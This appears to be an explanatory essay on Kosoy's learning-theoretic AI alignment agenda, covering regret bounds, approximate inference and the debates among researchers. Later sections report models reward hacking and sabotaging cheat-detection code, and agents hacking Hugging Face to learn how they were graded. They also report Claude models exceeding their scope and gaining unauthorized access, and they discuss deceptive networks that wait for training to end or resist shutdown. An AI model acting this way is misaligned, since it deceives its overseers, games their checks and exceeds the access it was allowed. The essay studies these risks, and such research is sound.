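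This design avoids learning about the physical world by trial and error, which is impossible in general because of traps. The prior over physical worlds stays fixed, and the learner uses simulations to find the controller program that does best under that prior. Regret should approach zero as training compute grows. The learner has to choose its simulations partly at random. If its choices were predictable, the imaginary adversary in its worst-case reasoning could let programs behave differently in exactly the cases the learner tests.

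The sketch of Physicalist Superimitation defines successful learning but doesn't give an algorithm that achieves it. It also leaves out the side effects of running simulations, such as harm from a simulated program that exploits a flaw in the computer or contains a suffering person. Regret only has to vanish in the limit of ample computing, so training could take longer than anyone could wait. Since planning with traps is NP-hard, no learner can be fast for every prior unless P = NP.

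Kosoy plans to develop the protocol through three kinds of model. The first is informal, and in 2023 she placed the protocol at this stage. The second is a toy model, which is rigorous but rests on unrealistic assumptions that researchers would gradually relax. At first, the toy model might require only that the AI be computable, or not even that. Later versions could require the AI to run in time polynomial in the number of states a hypothesis describes, and then in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description.

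The last of these steps is large. If the workshop described earlier had 100 machines instead of 20, it would have more than 10^30 joint states, but describing it would take only about 600 numbers. An algorithm whose running time grew with the number of states would be useless there, so the final toy model needs something like the frugal prior.

The third kind of model would be at least partly realistic. Kosoy's standard is that people could conceivably build the AI in a utopian scenario, for example if all AI capabilities research stopped and they had 100 years. Engineers would try to build a working system only once such a model existed. The 2025 revision brought the theory closer to a rigorous toy model, but physicalist agents still had no regret bounds or even a settled definition of regret.

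## What proofs say about approximate versions

Kosoy would accept anything from formally verified code with a proof to a program that follows the mathematics only loosely, as long as its designers can argue that the differences don't matter. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she adds that the final system might or might not resemble deep learning, depending mostly on what researchers discover about computational limits. Nobody has a fast algorithm with a good regret bound for a rich class of environments, so for now a program that follows the mathematics loosely looks easier to build. As with the programs that approximate AIXI, though, the proof can easily apply to a better agent than the one that runs.

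The simplest way to bound the harm from an approximation is to add up its losses. Suppose the exact algorithm has a regret of at most R(T) after T rounds, and the approximate version earns at most e less per round. The approximate version's regret is then at most R(T) + eT. If R(T) is √T and e is 0.01, the first term is 1,000 after a million rounds and the second is 10,000. The two terms are equal at 10,000 rounds, and in runs much longer than that, the approximation accounts for most of the bound. To keep the bound of order √T, the error has to shrink. For example, a loss of 1/√t in round t adds up to only about 2,000 over a million rounds.

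A permanent loss of 1% might be acceptable if the agent can recover from every mistake, but traps, which it can't recover from, make small error rates much more serious. Suppose the approximation causes a certain error with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per round. If the agent loses one unit of reward each time and continues, its expected loss over a million rounds is 10 units. If the error is fatal, the agent has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving all million rounds, and on average it loses 90% of the reward it could have earned. For a 99% chance of survival, the probability of a fatal error would have to be about 1 in 100 million per round. The same applies to an agent that asks a human before acting, if its approximate check sometimes fails to trigger the question.

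The addition also assumes a proven limit on e, the loss in reward. Engineers are more likely to have a limit on some error inside the algorithm, and a small internal error can cause a much larger loss in reward.

### Approximate beliefs

An agent that uses posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) with a complex model can't calculate its beliefs exactly, so it has to draw hypotheses from an approximation. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that average regret may no longer vanish, even if the approximation always stays within a small fixed distance of the exact beliefs and there are only two arms.

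The reason has to do with how statisticians measure the distance. The most common measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The average can use either the exact beliefs or the approximate ones as weights, and each choice can miss a serious error:

- Suppose the exact beliefs have become practically certain that arm A is better, but the approximation always gives arm B a 1% chance. With the exact beliefs as weights, the divergence is only about 0.01. But the agent pulls B in 1% of rounds for ever, so its regret grows in proportion to T.
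- Suppose the exact beliefs give B a 1% chance of being better and the approximation gives it none. With the approximate beliefs as weights, the divergence is again about 0.01. The agent never pulls B. If pulling A provides no information about which arm is better, the exact beliefs never change either, and an agent for which B is in fact better will never find out.

Phan and colleagues also simulated both kinds of error. The two arms had true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the agent initially expected 0.1 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation multiplied the spread of the agent's beliefs by 4.5, and the other multiplied it by 0.3. Over 100 rounds, both led to more regret than exact sampling. With the narrow beliefs, the agent mostly stayed with the worse arm. Once it has learned that this arm's average reward is about 0.5, an agent using exact sampling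 would still try the other arm in about 21% of rounds, but one sampling from the narrow beliefs would try it in only about 0.4%.

Occasional random pulls can fix this neglect of the better arm. If the agent pulls a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about 14 random pulls in a million rounds, but it never stops trying either arm. Phan and colleagues proved that average regret then goes to zero, even if the divergence weighted by the approximate beliefs is large. Random pulls don't help an agent that already pulls the worse arm too often, and in a world with traps a random action could be fatal.

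A fixed error can be harmless if the approximation is close to the exact beliefs by both measures. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proved this for arms that either give a reward or don't. Its algorithm ranks the arms by a high quantile of the approximate beliefs instead of by a random sample, and its regret is still about √T. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) extended the result to rewards that are linear in known features, where regret grows at the same rate as with exact beliefs but with larger constants. A fixed error in beliefs need not cause a fixed loss of reward, so these results don't contradict the simple addition. As the exact beliefs settle on the right arm, an approximation that is close by both measures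 has to settle on it too.

Variational inference, one of the most popular approximation methods, usually minimizes only the divergence weighted by the approximate beliefs. Checking both divergences would require knowing the exact beliefs, and engineers use the approximation to avoid calculating those beliefs.

The proofs are also harder because the agent's choices determine what it learns. With exact posterior sampling, errors about the best action cancel on average, so a proof has to bound only the errors about the action the agent chose. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that with approximate sampling, a proof has to bound both kinds of error. Trying an action tends to correct errors about it, but an agent that underrates the best action may never try it.

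### Errors that shrink with experience

*Isoperimetry is All We Need* (Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu, 2024) gives a more general condition for MDPs that restart after every episode. The extra regret in an episode is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.0001 can lose on the order of 1% of the reward at stake. If the divergence stays constant, the bound allows total regret to grow in proportion to the number of episodes. If the divergence in episode l shrinks at least as fast as 1/l, total regret is of the same order as with exact beliefs.

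Their algorithm meets this condition by using Langevin sampling, a random walk through the space of hypotheses that drifts towards the more probable ones. A longer walk gives a better sample, so the algorithm takes more steps as data accumulate. In the most favourable cases they analyse, the bound on the number of steps grows roughly as l^1.5, where l is the episode number, so the bound is about a thousand times higher for episode 10,000 than for episode 100. The proof requires the beliefs to have a shape that keeps the walk from getting stuck for long. Jorge and colleagues also ran the algorithm with a neural network as its model in a simulated reaching task, where it learned quickly, but they note that the network may not meet this requirement. Their theorem also allows approximation only in the beliefs, and the algorithm must still find the best policy for each MDP it draws.

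When the learner only predicts, approximation can add less loss. Ohn (2026) shows in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* that the extra loss in a round is at most proportional to sa + a², where s is the distance from the exact beliefs to the truth and a is the distance from the approximate beliefs to the exact ones. An error in the approximation therefore matters less once the exact beliefs have nearly converged. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1 and s is 1/√t in round t. If a also shrinks as 1/√t, the extra loss over a million rounds is at most about 29. If a stays at 0.01, the bound is about 120, mostly because a² adds the same amount every round.

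In one of Ohn's examples, the model has infinitely many unknown numbers and the program updates its beliefs about only the first m. It leaves its beliefs about the rest unchanged, because the data don't yet contain enough information about them to matter. With the right m, regret grows at the best possible rate, while memory grows more slowly than the number of rounds and each update takes constant work. This is the kind of argument Kosoy hopes for, in which the theory shows what a program can safely leave out. But Ohn assumes the data come from a fixed truth, not from an adversary, so the theorem doesn't cover infra-Bayesian learning.

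### Models that are slightly wrong

An agent can calculate its beliefs perfectly and still have the wrong model. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied a learner that treats rewards as a weighted sum of d known features when the true average rewards differ from such a sum by up to e. With k actions and n rounds, its regret is at most about

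√(dn · log k) + en√d,

leaving out constants and some logarithms. The second term is larger than the simple addition suggests, by a factor of √d. With 100 features and an e of 0.01, it comes to 100,000 over a million rounds instead of 10,000. When there are about as many actions as rounds, no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

The password game shows why a nearly correct model can be of so little use. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and the vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the learner used the winning action's features as its weights, it would predict exactly 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other. The linear model is therefore accurate to within 0.1 for every action. But the learner doesn't know these weights,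 and it has to try about half of the actions on average to find the winner. With 20,000 features, there can be about 70 billion actions.

An agent looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, which is often one the model overrates. Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor's score is its average error on typical cases.

The factor is even larger when actions have lasting effects. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a learner with a simulator that can start from any state. Their bound on its loss is proportional to e√d/(1 − γ)², where e is the model's prediction error, d is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, total discounted reward is at most 100. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if the model predicts this total to within 0.001 for every policy in every state.

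### Approximate solvers

Finding the best decision may be NP-hard even with the right model and exact beliefs. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) gives the example of a delivery company that has to choose its route every morning before it knows the traffic. A fast solver can guarantee a route that takes at most α times as long as the quickest one.

A natural method is to run the solver each day on the total of all past costs. With an exact solver and some added randomness, this method has low regret, but with an approximate solver it can have very high regret. Suppose there are 100 options, each of which costs 1 per day for the first 100 days. After that, the options take turns costing 1 per day for 100 days, while the others cost nothing. During an option's turn, its past total is below 200 and the lowest total is at least 100. A solver that is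 allowed to be wrong by a factor of two may therefore recommend that option on every day of its turn. Over 10,100 days the company pays 10,100, although any fixed option would have cost only 200.

Kakade and colleagues showed how to convert any solver that is within a factor α of optimal into a learning algorithm, provided that costs are linear. If the algorithm sees the costs of all options after each round, its average cost over T rounds is at most α times that of the best fixed option, plus an excess that falls as 1/√T. Their algorithm may call the solver very many times. In *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber (2017) reduced this to about log T calls per round on average, with an excess that falls more slowly, as T^(−1/3).

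The factor α remains however long the algorithm runs. If α is 1.1 and the best option has an average loss of 0.3 per round, the algorithm may lose 0.03 more per round, or 30,000 over a million rounds. Kakade and colleagues note that when a better approximation is NP-hard, no fast learning algorithm can be expected to do better than this. In such problems, limited computing makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, and more data won't prevent that.

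### Counting the error as uncertainty

Infra-Bayesianism offers a reply to some of these results. Because its hypotheses are sets, they can include the model's own error. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a self-driving car can use physical laws and common driving habits to predict much of what other cars will do, but it can't predict the quirks of individual drivers or which objects will next come within sensor range. A hypothesis can be precise about the predictable behavior and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy object that bounds like that of Lattimore and colleagues typically require a model to be about equally accurate everywhere, whereas realistic models often fail outside particular regions.

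Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also express an agnostic regret bound, which doesn't assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. The bound limits regret to the sum of a term that grows more slowly than T and a term proportional to T times the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy thinks that a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't automatically satisfy such a bound, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes replacing each ordinary hypothesis with an infra-Bayesian one. Roughly, the adversary may swap the original hypothesis for any other environment, but has to compensate the agent in proportion to the distance between the two. An agent that learns the new hypotheses in the usual infra-Bayesian sense satisfies the agnostic bound for the original ones.

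Writing the error into a credal set leaves the term proportional to T in place and only hides it in the benchmark. Suppose a model predicts that an action yields a reward of 0.6 per round, with an error of up to 0.15, and a safe alternative yields 0.5. The worst case for the action is 0.45, so the agent takes the alternative. If the model was right, the agent gives up a reward of 100,000 over a million rounds, but its regret is zero because regret is measured against the best guaranteed reward. If the error were at most 0.05, the worst case would be 0.55 and the agent would choose the better action. Caution therefore loses no reward when the error is small compared with the differences between the options.

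Small errors also add up over many steps, so the agent will prefer short plans even when long ones would work. With traps, the guarantee can become useless. If the credal set allows every action a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal, no policy can guarantee more than a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds, so the worst-case rule hardly distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one.

A wider credal set also doesn't account for shortcuts in the agent's own calculations. The set describes the environment, and the regret bounds still assume that the agent carries out its algorithm exactly. An engineer could treat the program's mistakes as part of the environment, for instance by assuming that each chosen action has up to a 1% chance of being replaced by a different one. The guarantee would then depend on that limit being correct. Such a limit seems hard to establish for a trained network,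 whose mistakes may be systematic because it has learned a different goal.

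## Evidence from trained neural networks

An engineer who wanted to run one of these algorithms might use a neural network for whichever step takes too long, such as weighing the hypotheses or searching for the best policy. Gradient descent would train the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its score on examples. But the theorem would still be about an agent that carries out the step exactly. The network could have learned anything that scores well on the examples, including planning towards a goal of its own, so the one part of the algorithm that the proof doesn't cover could contain a learned optimizer.

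Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of learned optimizers in 2019, raised this objection in a 2021 online discussion with Kosoy, Christiano and others. They were discussing an imitation algorithm that has a proof but would need far too much computation for a realistic problem.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts. The agent has a list of possible models of the demonstrator, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. On each move it does the following:

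1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the models it kept gives to that action.
3. It takes each action with this lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.3 to turning right, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The agent turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. As in Kosoy's delegative algorithm, a malign model can't make the agent take a fatal action that the demonstrator would never take, as long as the true model is among those the agent keeps.

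The probability that the agent ever drops the true model is at most α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent asks the demonstrator less and less often. They tested it on an imaginary travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients who leave if the choices don't suit them. The test used about half a million possible models and an α of 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked about 487 times per run and no client left.

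The proof guarantees far less than this. If all the models start with equal weights, the bound on the number of questions becomes informative only after about 10^50 steps. Another theorem bounds the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. For a run of this length, that bound is informative only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point, so in practice it covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

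The agent is computable if its models are programs that run in linear time, but it would have to weigh an enormous number of them. The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be among these models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

### Hubinger's objection

Cohen announced the result online as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment means that a trained model pursues the goal it was trained on. Hubinger first replied that the proof assumed away the problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that in the proof, Bayesian updating represents the training process, and the models it chooses between may well be optimizers with bad goals. Hubinger accepted this and withdrew his objection, but still thought most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent differs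 from perfect Bayesian updating.

Cohen and colleagues' agent is safe because it compares many models. Gradient descent produces only one, a network that scores well and is easy to reach in small steps. If that network is malign, there is no true model to compare it with. Hubinger expected engineers to prefer gradient descent however much computing power they had, because it uses that power much more efficiently. Christiano likewise expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time.

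Considering many hypotheses could require a very large number of questions and much more computation. Kosoy sketched a simplified version of the algorithm in which the number of questions grows roughly as ε/δ, where ε is the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses and δ is the weight of the true one. Christiano thought this ratio might well be 2^100 or more. He added that the computation needed for each prediction would rise by the same factor if the agent would otherwise have run only one hypothesis.

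Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and that larger networks seem to differ even less. If ten networks each miss a danger 10% of the time, they all miss it once in 10 billion cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always fail together. Cohen agreed that the networks' errors could be correlated, and said he had solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

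To assess how likely gradient descent is to find a malign network, Hubinger compared two planners that differ only in their goals. The honest planner must contain a full description of what its designers want. The deceptive planner can have almost any goal, however simple, because it behaves well during training as a means to that goal. If the intended goal takes 50 more bits to describe than the deceptive planner's goal, a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the deceptive planner by 2^50 to 1.

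Cohen thought the non-deceptive model had the advantage. A deceptive model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the right answer should be a simpler model by itself. Christiano answered that a part can take longer to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither of them measured a real network. Cohen and Hutter's later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), rejects six arguments that an advanced imitation learner could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues.

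Kosoy also proposed training a network in artificial worlds drawn at random from a simplicity prior, where it could learn when to predict and when to ask without its mistakes harming anyone. If it succeeded in n such worlds, its chance of failing in another would be of the order of 1/n. Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could wait for a sign that training was over, such as the factors of a number too large for its trainers to factor. Kosoy replied that no such sign could exist if the real world were effectively another draw from the same prior. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lay in this assumption, and seriously doubted that it would hold in practice. The assumption is a form of realizability, which infra-Bayesianism was designed to avoid assuming.

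### A prior that nobody can describe

Kosoy's more general reply is that even deep reinforcement learning has vanishing regret relative to some natural prior, although nobody can yet describe the prior or say how fast regret vanishes. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but didn't think this meant anyone could get error bounds for it.

The claim is a good reason to look for the prior, but it can't support a safety argument until somebody finds that prior. Almost any algorithm has low regret relative to some prior. For example, a program that always presses the left button has zero regret relative to a prior that contains only worlds where the left button is best. Kosoy therefore requires the prior to be natural, but without a description of the prior, nobody can check whether it is natural, whether it includes a good approximation of the real world,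 or how much weight it gives to malign hypotheses.

The unknown rate is just as serious. An agent that did nothing useful for its first trillion rounds and then acted perfectly would have vanishing average regret. The same is true of an agent that did something harmful in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on but otherwise behaved well, as long as each harm was limited and reversible.

Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers already learn with something like the frugal prior. If they do, researchers might discover that prior by studying trained networks, and then design an algorithm that uses it explicitly. But a prior that makes learning fast may still contain malign hypotheses, so discovering it wouldn't by itself make the existing networks safe.

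Byrnes doubts that capable AI will be close to Bayesian in any useful sense. An algorithm that updates weights on a list of hypotheses has no goals of its own, but he expects it to fall far short of humans at inventing new concepts. He thinks inventing concepts requires reinforcement learning on thoughts, where a system tries out ideas and is rewarded for useful ones. Such a system might learn to plan, and then discover that stopping people from switching it off would help it understand more.

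Kosoy can reply that a regret bound limits the lost reward whatever happens inside the algorithm. Byrnes argues that for such a system, nobody could prove the bound without first dealing with the goals the system forms. Companies now train their leading models by reinforcement learning on long chains of written reasoning, which is closer to his description than to a list of weighted hypotheses. The most capable systems were therefore built in the way he considers dangerous, though this doesn't show that a Bayesian design would fail.

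### What trained networks have learned

The CoinRun agent that ran to the wall instead of looking for the coin had learned an unintended but harmless goal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first trained a language model on documents about ways to cheat in programming tests, such as making a program exit early and report success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such tricks worked.

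The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained learned to cheat on programming tasks, and at about the same time it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. When asked to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So what the model learned depended on more than which answers were rewarded.

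Models also cheat without having read such documents. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). In a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),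 the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Neither incident was a controlled experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the behavior came from learning a wrong goal and how much from misunderstanding the limits of the task.

All these results concern general-purpose models that can write programs and carry out long plans. A small network that only estimates the value of a position has much less capacity for a hidden goal. But a network that searches for policies with a high score would be in much the same situation as o3 when it could see the scoring program. Training will reward the network for exploiting any error in the hypothesis or in the program that calculates the score. A network capable enough to replace planning in a complex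 world would also be more like the general-purpose models.

A component can be unsafe even if it learned exactly what it was supposed to. Engineers often train a network to predict what people would do, then penalize a reinforcement learning agent for departing from those predictions. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail even with an ideal Bayesian predictor. Suppose the agent reaches a situation unlike any in the data, and the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a person falling silent there for good. An agent that falls silent for 10,000 steps, which a real person might never do, incurs a total penalty of only ln(1,000,000), or about 14, because after the first few silent steps the predictor assigns high probability to more silence.

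They propose instead to allow only actions that the person might take, which resembles the cautious imitator of 2021. This design is still theoretical and would again require comparing many models.

### How far testing falls short

Engineers can still test a network that has no proven guarantee. If they run it 43 times under realistic conditions and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 7%. An agent needs a failure rate below roughly 1 in 100 million per round to survive a million rounds with 99% probability, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 300 million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would be weak evidence of how often the network fails in use if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

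Checking what a model did is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in transcripts from runs with internet access that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no other case as serious.

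Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned ones, tests of the current models and monitoring of their use. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

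METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

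An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, whereas a regret bound would still hold for a more capable agent. Better tests could narrow this gap, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the benchmark.

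### What would have to be proved

Kosoy cites a proof by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues that gradient descent on a large enough three-layer network can learn whatever a smaller, similar network with smooth enough activation functions can express. The theorem covers learning from a fixed set of examples, not an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Other theorems show that extremely wide networks behave like kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new case with earlier ones. Kosoy has suggested using this connection to measure how confident a network should be. But real networks also learn new ways of representing their inputs, which the simplest versions of these theorems don't account for.

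A different kind of theorem limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose engineers train a network on 100 million independent examples and can compress it to a million bits. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples is at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the training examples. This bound holds whatever goals the network has, but it limits only the average error over examples from the same source as the training examples. A deceptive network that waits for a rare signal before misbehaving could satisfy the bound, and an agent's own actions may take it into situations that its training examples didn't cover.

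A network could replace the ideal step in a proof only if its output were close enough to the ideal output for every input the agent could meet, including those its own actions lead to. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program to prove statements about every input in a given range for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Engineers would also have to state precisely what the network should do. According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, most research on inner alignment up to 2021 was informal or only partly formal.

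Engineers could sometimes check the network's answers without understanding the network. Suppose it estimates the best achievable future reward for each state of a known MDP with 1,000 states and a discount factor of 0.99. An ordinary program can quickly recalculate every estimate by looking one step ahead. If no estimate changes by more than 0.001, all of them are within 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 of the true values, on a scale that runs up to 100. The check would catch any larger error, even one produced by a learned optimizer inside the network.

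But an MDP of this size is also small enough to solve without a network. The workshop with 100 machines has more than 10^30 joint states, too many for the program to check separately, so it would need a shortcut based on the problem's structure. Choosing a hypothesis is harder to check than planning. A program can confirm that a network's proposed hypothesis fits the data, but it can't rule out that the network missed an important alternative. Cohen and colleagues' imitator and Kosoy's IUCB both need that ruled out, because the imitator must keep the true model on its list and IUCB must find the most optimistic hypothesis that the data still allow.

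## Researchers' judgements on time and competition

Nobody can prove how long it will take to find a fast algorithm with a good regret bound, or whether trained networks will become dangerous first. Forecasts on both questions rest only on experts' personal judgement, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the numbers.

### The case for finishing the theory first

At the end of 2023, Kosoy described the plan she would like the world to follow. Governments and companies would stop as much other work on AI capabilities as they could. Researchers would develop the theory until they could propose an alignment protocol with high confidence, ideally leaving any results that make AI more capable until last. They would then run experiments that would do little harm even if the theory was wrong, and return to the theory whenever a test failed. The plan ends with an "AI defence system", an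 AI that can protect people from dangerous AIs built by others.

Companies that take safety seriously describe a different plan, in which they find an advance, align the new system, test it and repeat. Kosoy objects that less careful rivals can copy an advance and build on it before anyone has worked out how to align it. She also doubts that companies can measure alignment. A model that does what customers want may stop doing so once it no longer depends on people, and she imagines AIs that cooperate until humans have gradually handed the economy over to them, then turn on the humans. Tools that read a network's reasoning might reveal such a plan, but without a theory nobody could be sure that they worked. A new kind of design could also make the existing alignment methods useless, and the company would then have to start again while its secrets leaked.

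Christiano, who spent much of his career on trained systems, shares the worry about secrecy. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligent model, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

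Kosoy thinks a competent civilization would follow her plan, but she concedes that this doesn't make it the best plan for ours. She thinks the main way it can fail is that somebody else builds a dangerous AI before the theory is ready.

### What the critics dispute

David Matolcsi has a background in pure mathematics and wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. After three and a half months in a research programme with Kosoy as his mentor, he published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023.

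Matolcsi accepts that a theory of ideal agents can sometimes predict what a messy real one will do. An ideal chess player, which searches every line of play to the end, would never fall for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches beginners. Garry Kasparov and the program AlphaZero are close enough to the ideal that they wouldn't either, and this is much easier to work out from the ideal than from their neurons. But he doubts that the first dangerous AI will be that close to any ideal. He pictures it as roughly as capable as Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller together, with the ability to copy itself. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents wouldn't have helped a British general predict Napoleon's next move.

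This is a good objection to using the theory to predict what trained networks will do. It matters less for an algorithm that engineers derive from the theory, because they can try to keep the program close to the ideal. Matolcsi's objection to such an algorithm is about time. He expects opaque training methods to produce a transformative AI before anyone has a method that people understand. Kosoy answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a theory is useful even to people who never calculate anything with it. For example, an engineer who knows what heat, work and temperature are will reason better about engines.

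Some of the review is out of date. Matolcsi complained that infra-Bayesianism consisted mostly of definitions and conjectures, although he found the output impressive for two people. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 partly address that complaint. He also considered infra-Bayesian physicalism a failure because an agent following it couldn't treat any computation as bad, and he saw no way to fix this without changing the whole framework. The 2025 revision removed this restriction.

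Matolcsi still doubts the protocol's aim. He doesn't want an AI to infer his values and then maximize them, because the universe may contain surprises that nobody anticipated in the proofs. For example, an AI might work out that random fluctuations will form conscious brains long after the last stars have died, and find a philosophical argument that their welfare matters. Matolcsi would want it to report this and let people decide what to do. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction corrigibility. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that would be especially hard to formalize. She told Matolcsi that her answers to his objections might be completely wrong, but that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to find out than philosophical argument.

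Other critics doubt that rigour makes an AI safer. A commenter on Kosoy's plan pointed out that it combines two separate ideas, taking more time and relying on mathematics, and saw little evidence for the second. The commenter also argued that systems built from explicit logic or probability are no easier to interpret or make provably safe than neural networks. An explicit Bayesian program that had learned about the real world might have millions of variables, and a variable labelled "human" might not correspond to humans.

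A regret bound doesn't require anyone to interpret those variables. But the objection applies to Physicalist Superimitation, which has to find the user and the user's values inside each hypothesis.

The same commenter noted that machine learning and psychology use mathematics without relying much on proofs. Someone replied that these fields may just not be mature enough yet to produce a safe AI, and the commenter agreed that practice in other fields doesn't settle the question. Kosoy answers critics who think the theory may be impossible by saying that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt at it before trying something else. This is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make success more likely.

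### The cost of a provable system

Kosoy told Petillo that a safe AI also has to be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AIs, which requires superhuman planning. She thinks Physicalist Superimitation would give up little capability, because the AI would pursue its user's goals directly and its plans wouldn't have to be simple enough for people to understand.

The protocol might still need more computing than an ordinary agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three possible reasons:

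- The function that the AI optimizes has an unusual structure.
- Designers may have to adjust the prior to deal with traps.
- They may also have to adjust it to deal with harmful side effects of running simulations.

Kosoy doesn't know how large this overhead would be. She thinks it might be small, or that researchers might prove a large one is unavoidable.

Suppose the computing power available to AI developers doubles every year. A provable system that needs 10 times as much computing power as a trained system of the same ability will then arrive a little over three years later, and one that needs 1,000 times as much will arrive ten years later. If the factor is 2^100, which Christiano thought possible for an imitator that compares many hypotheses, the delay is a century. Better training algorithms would lengthen these delays.

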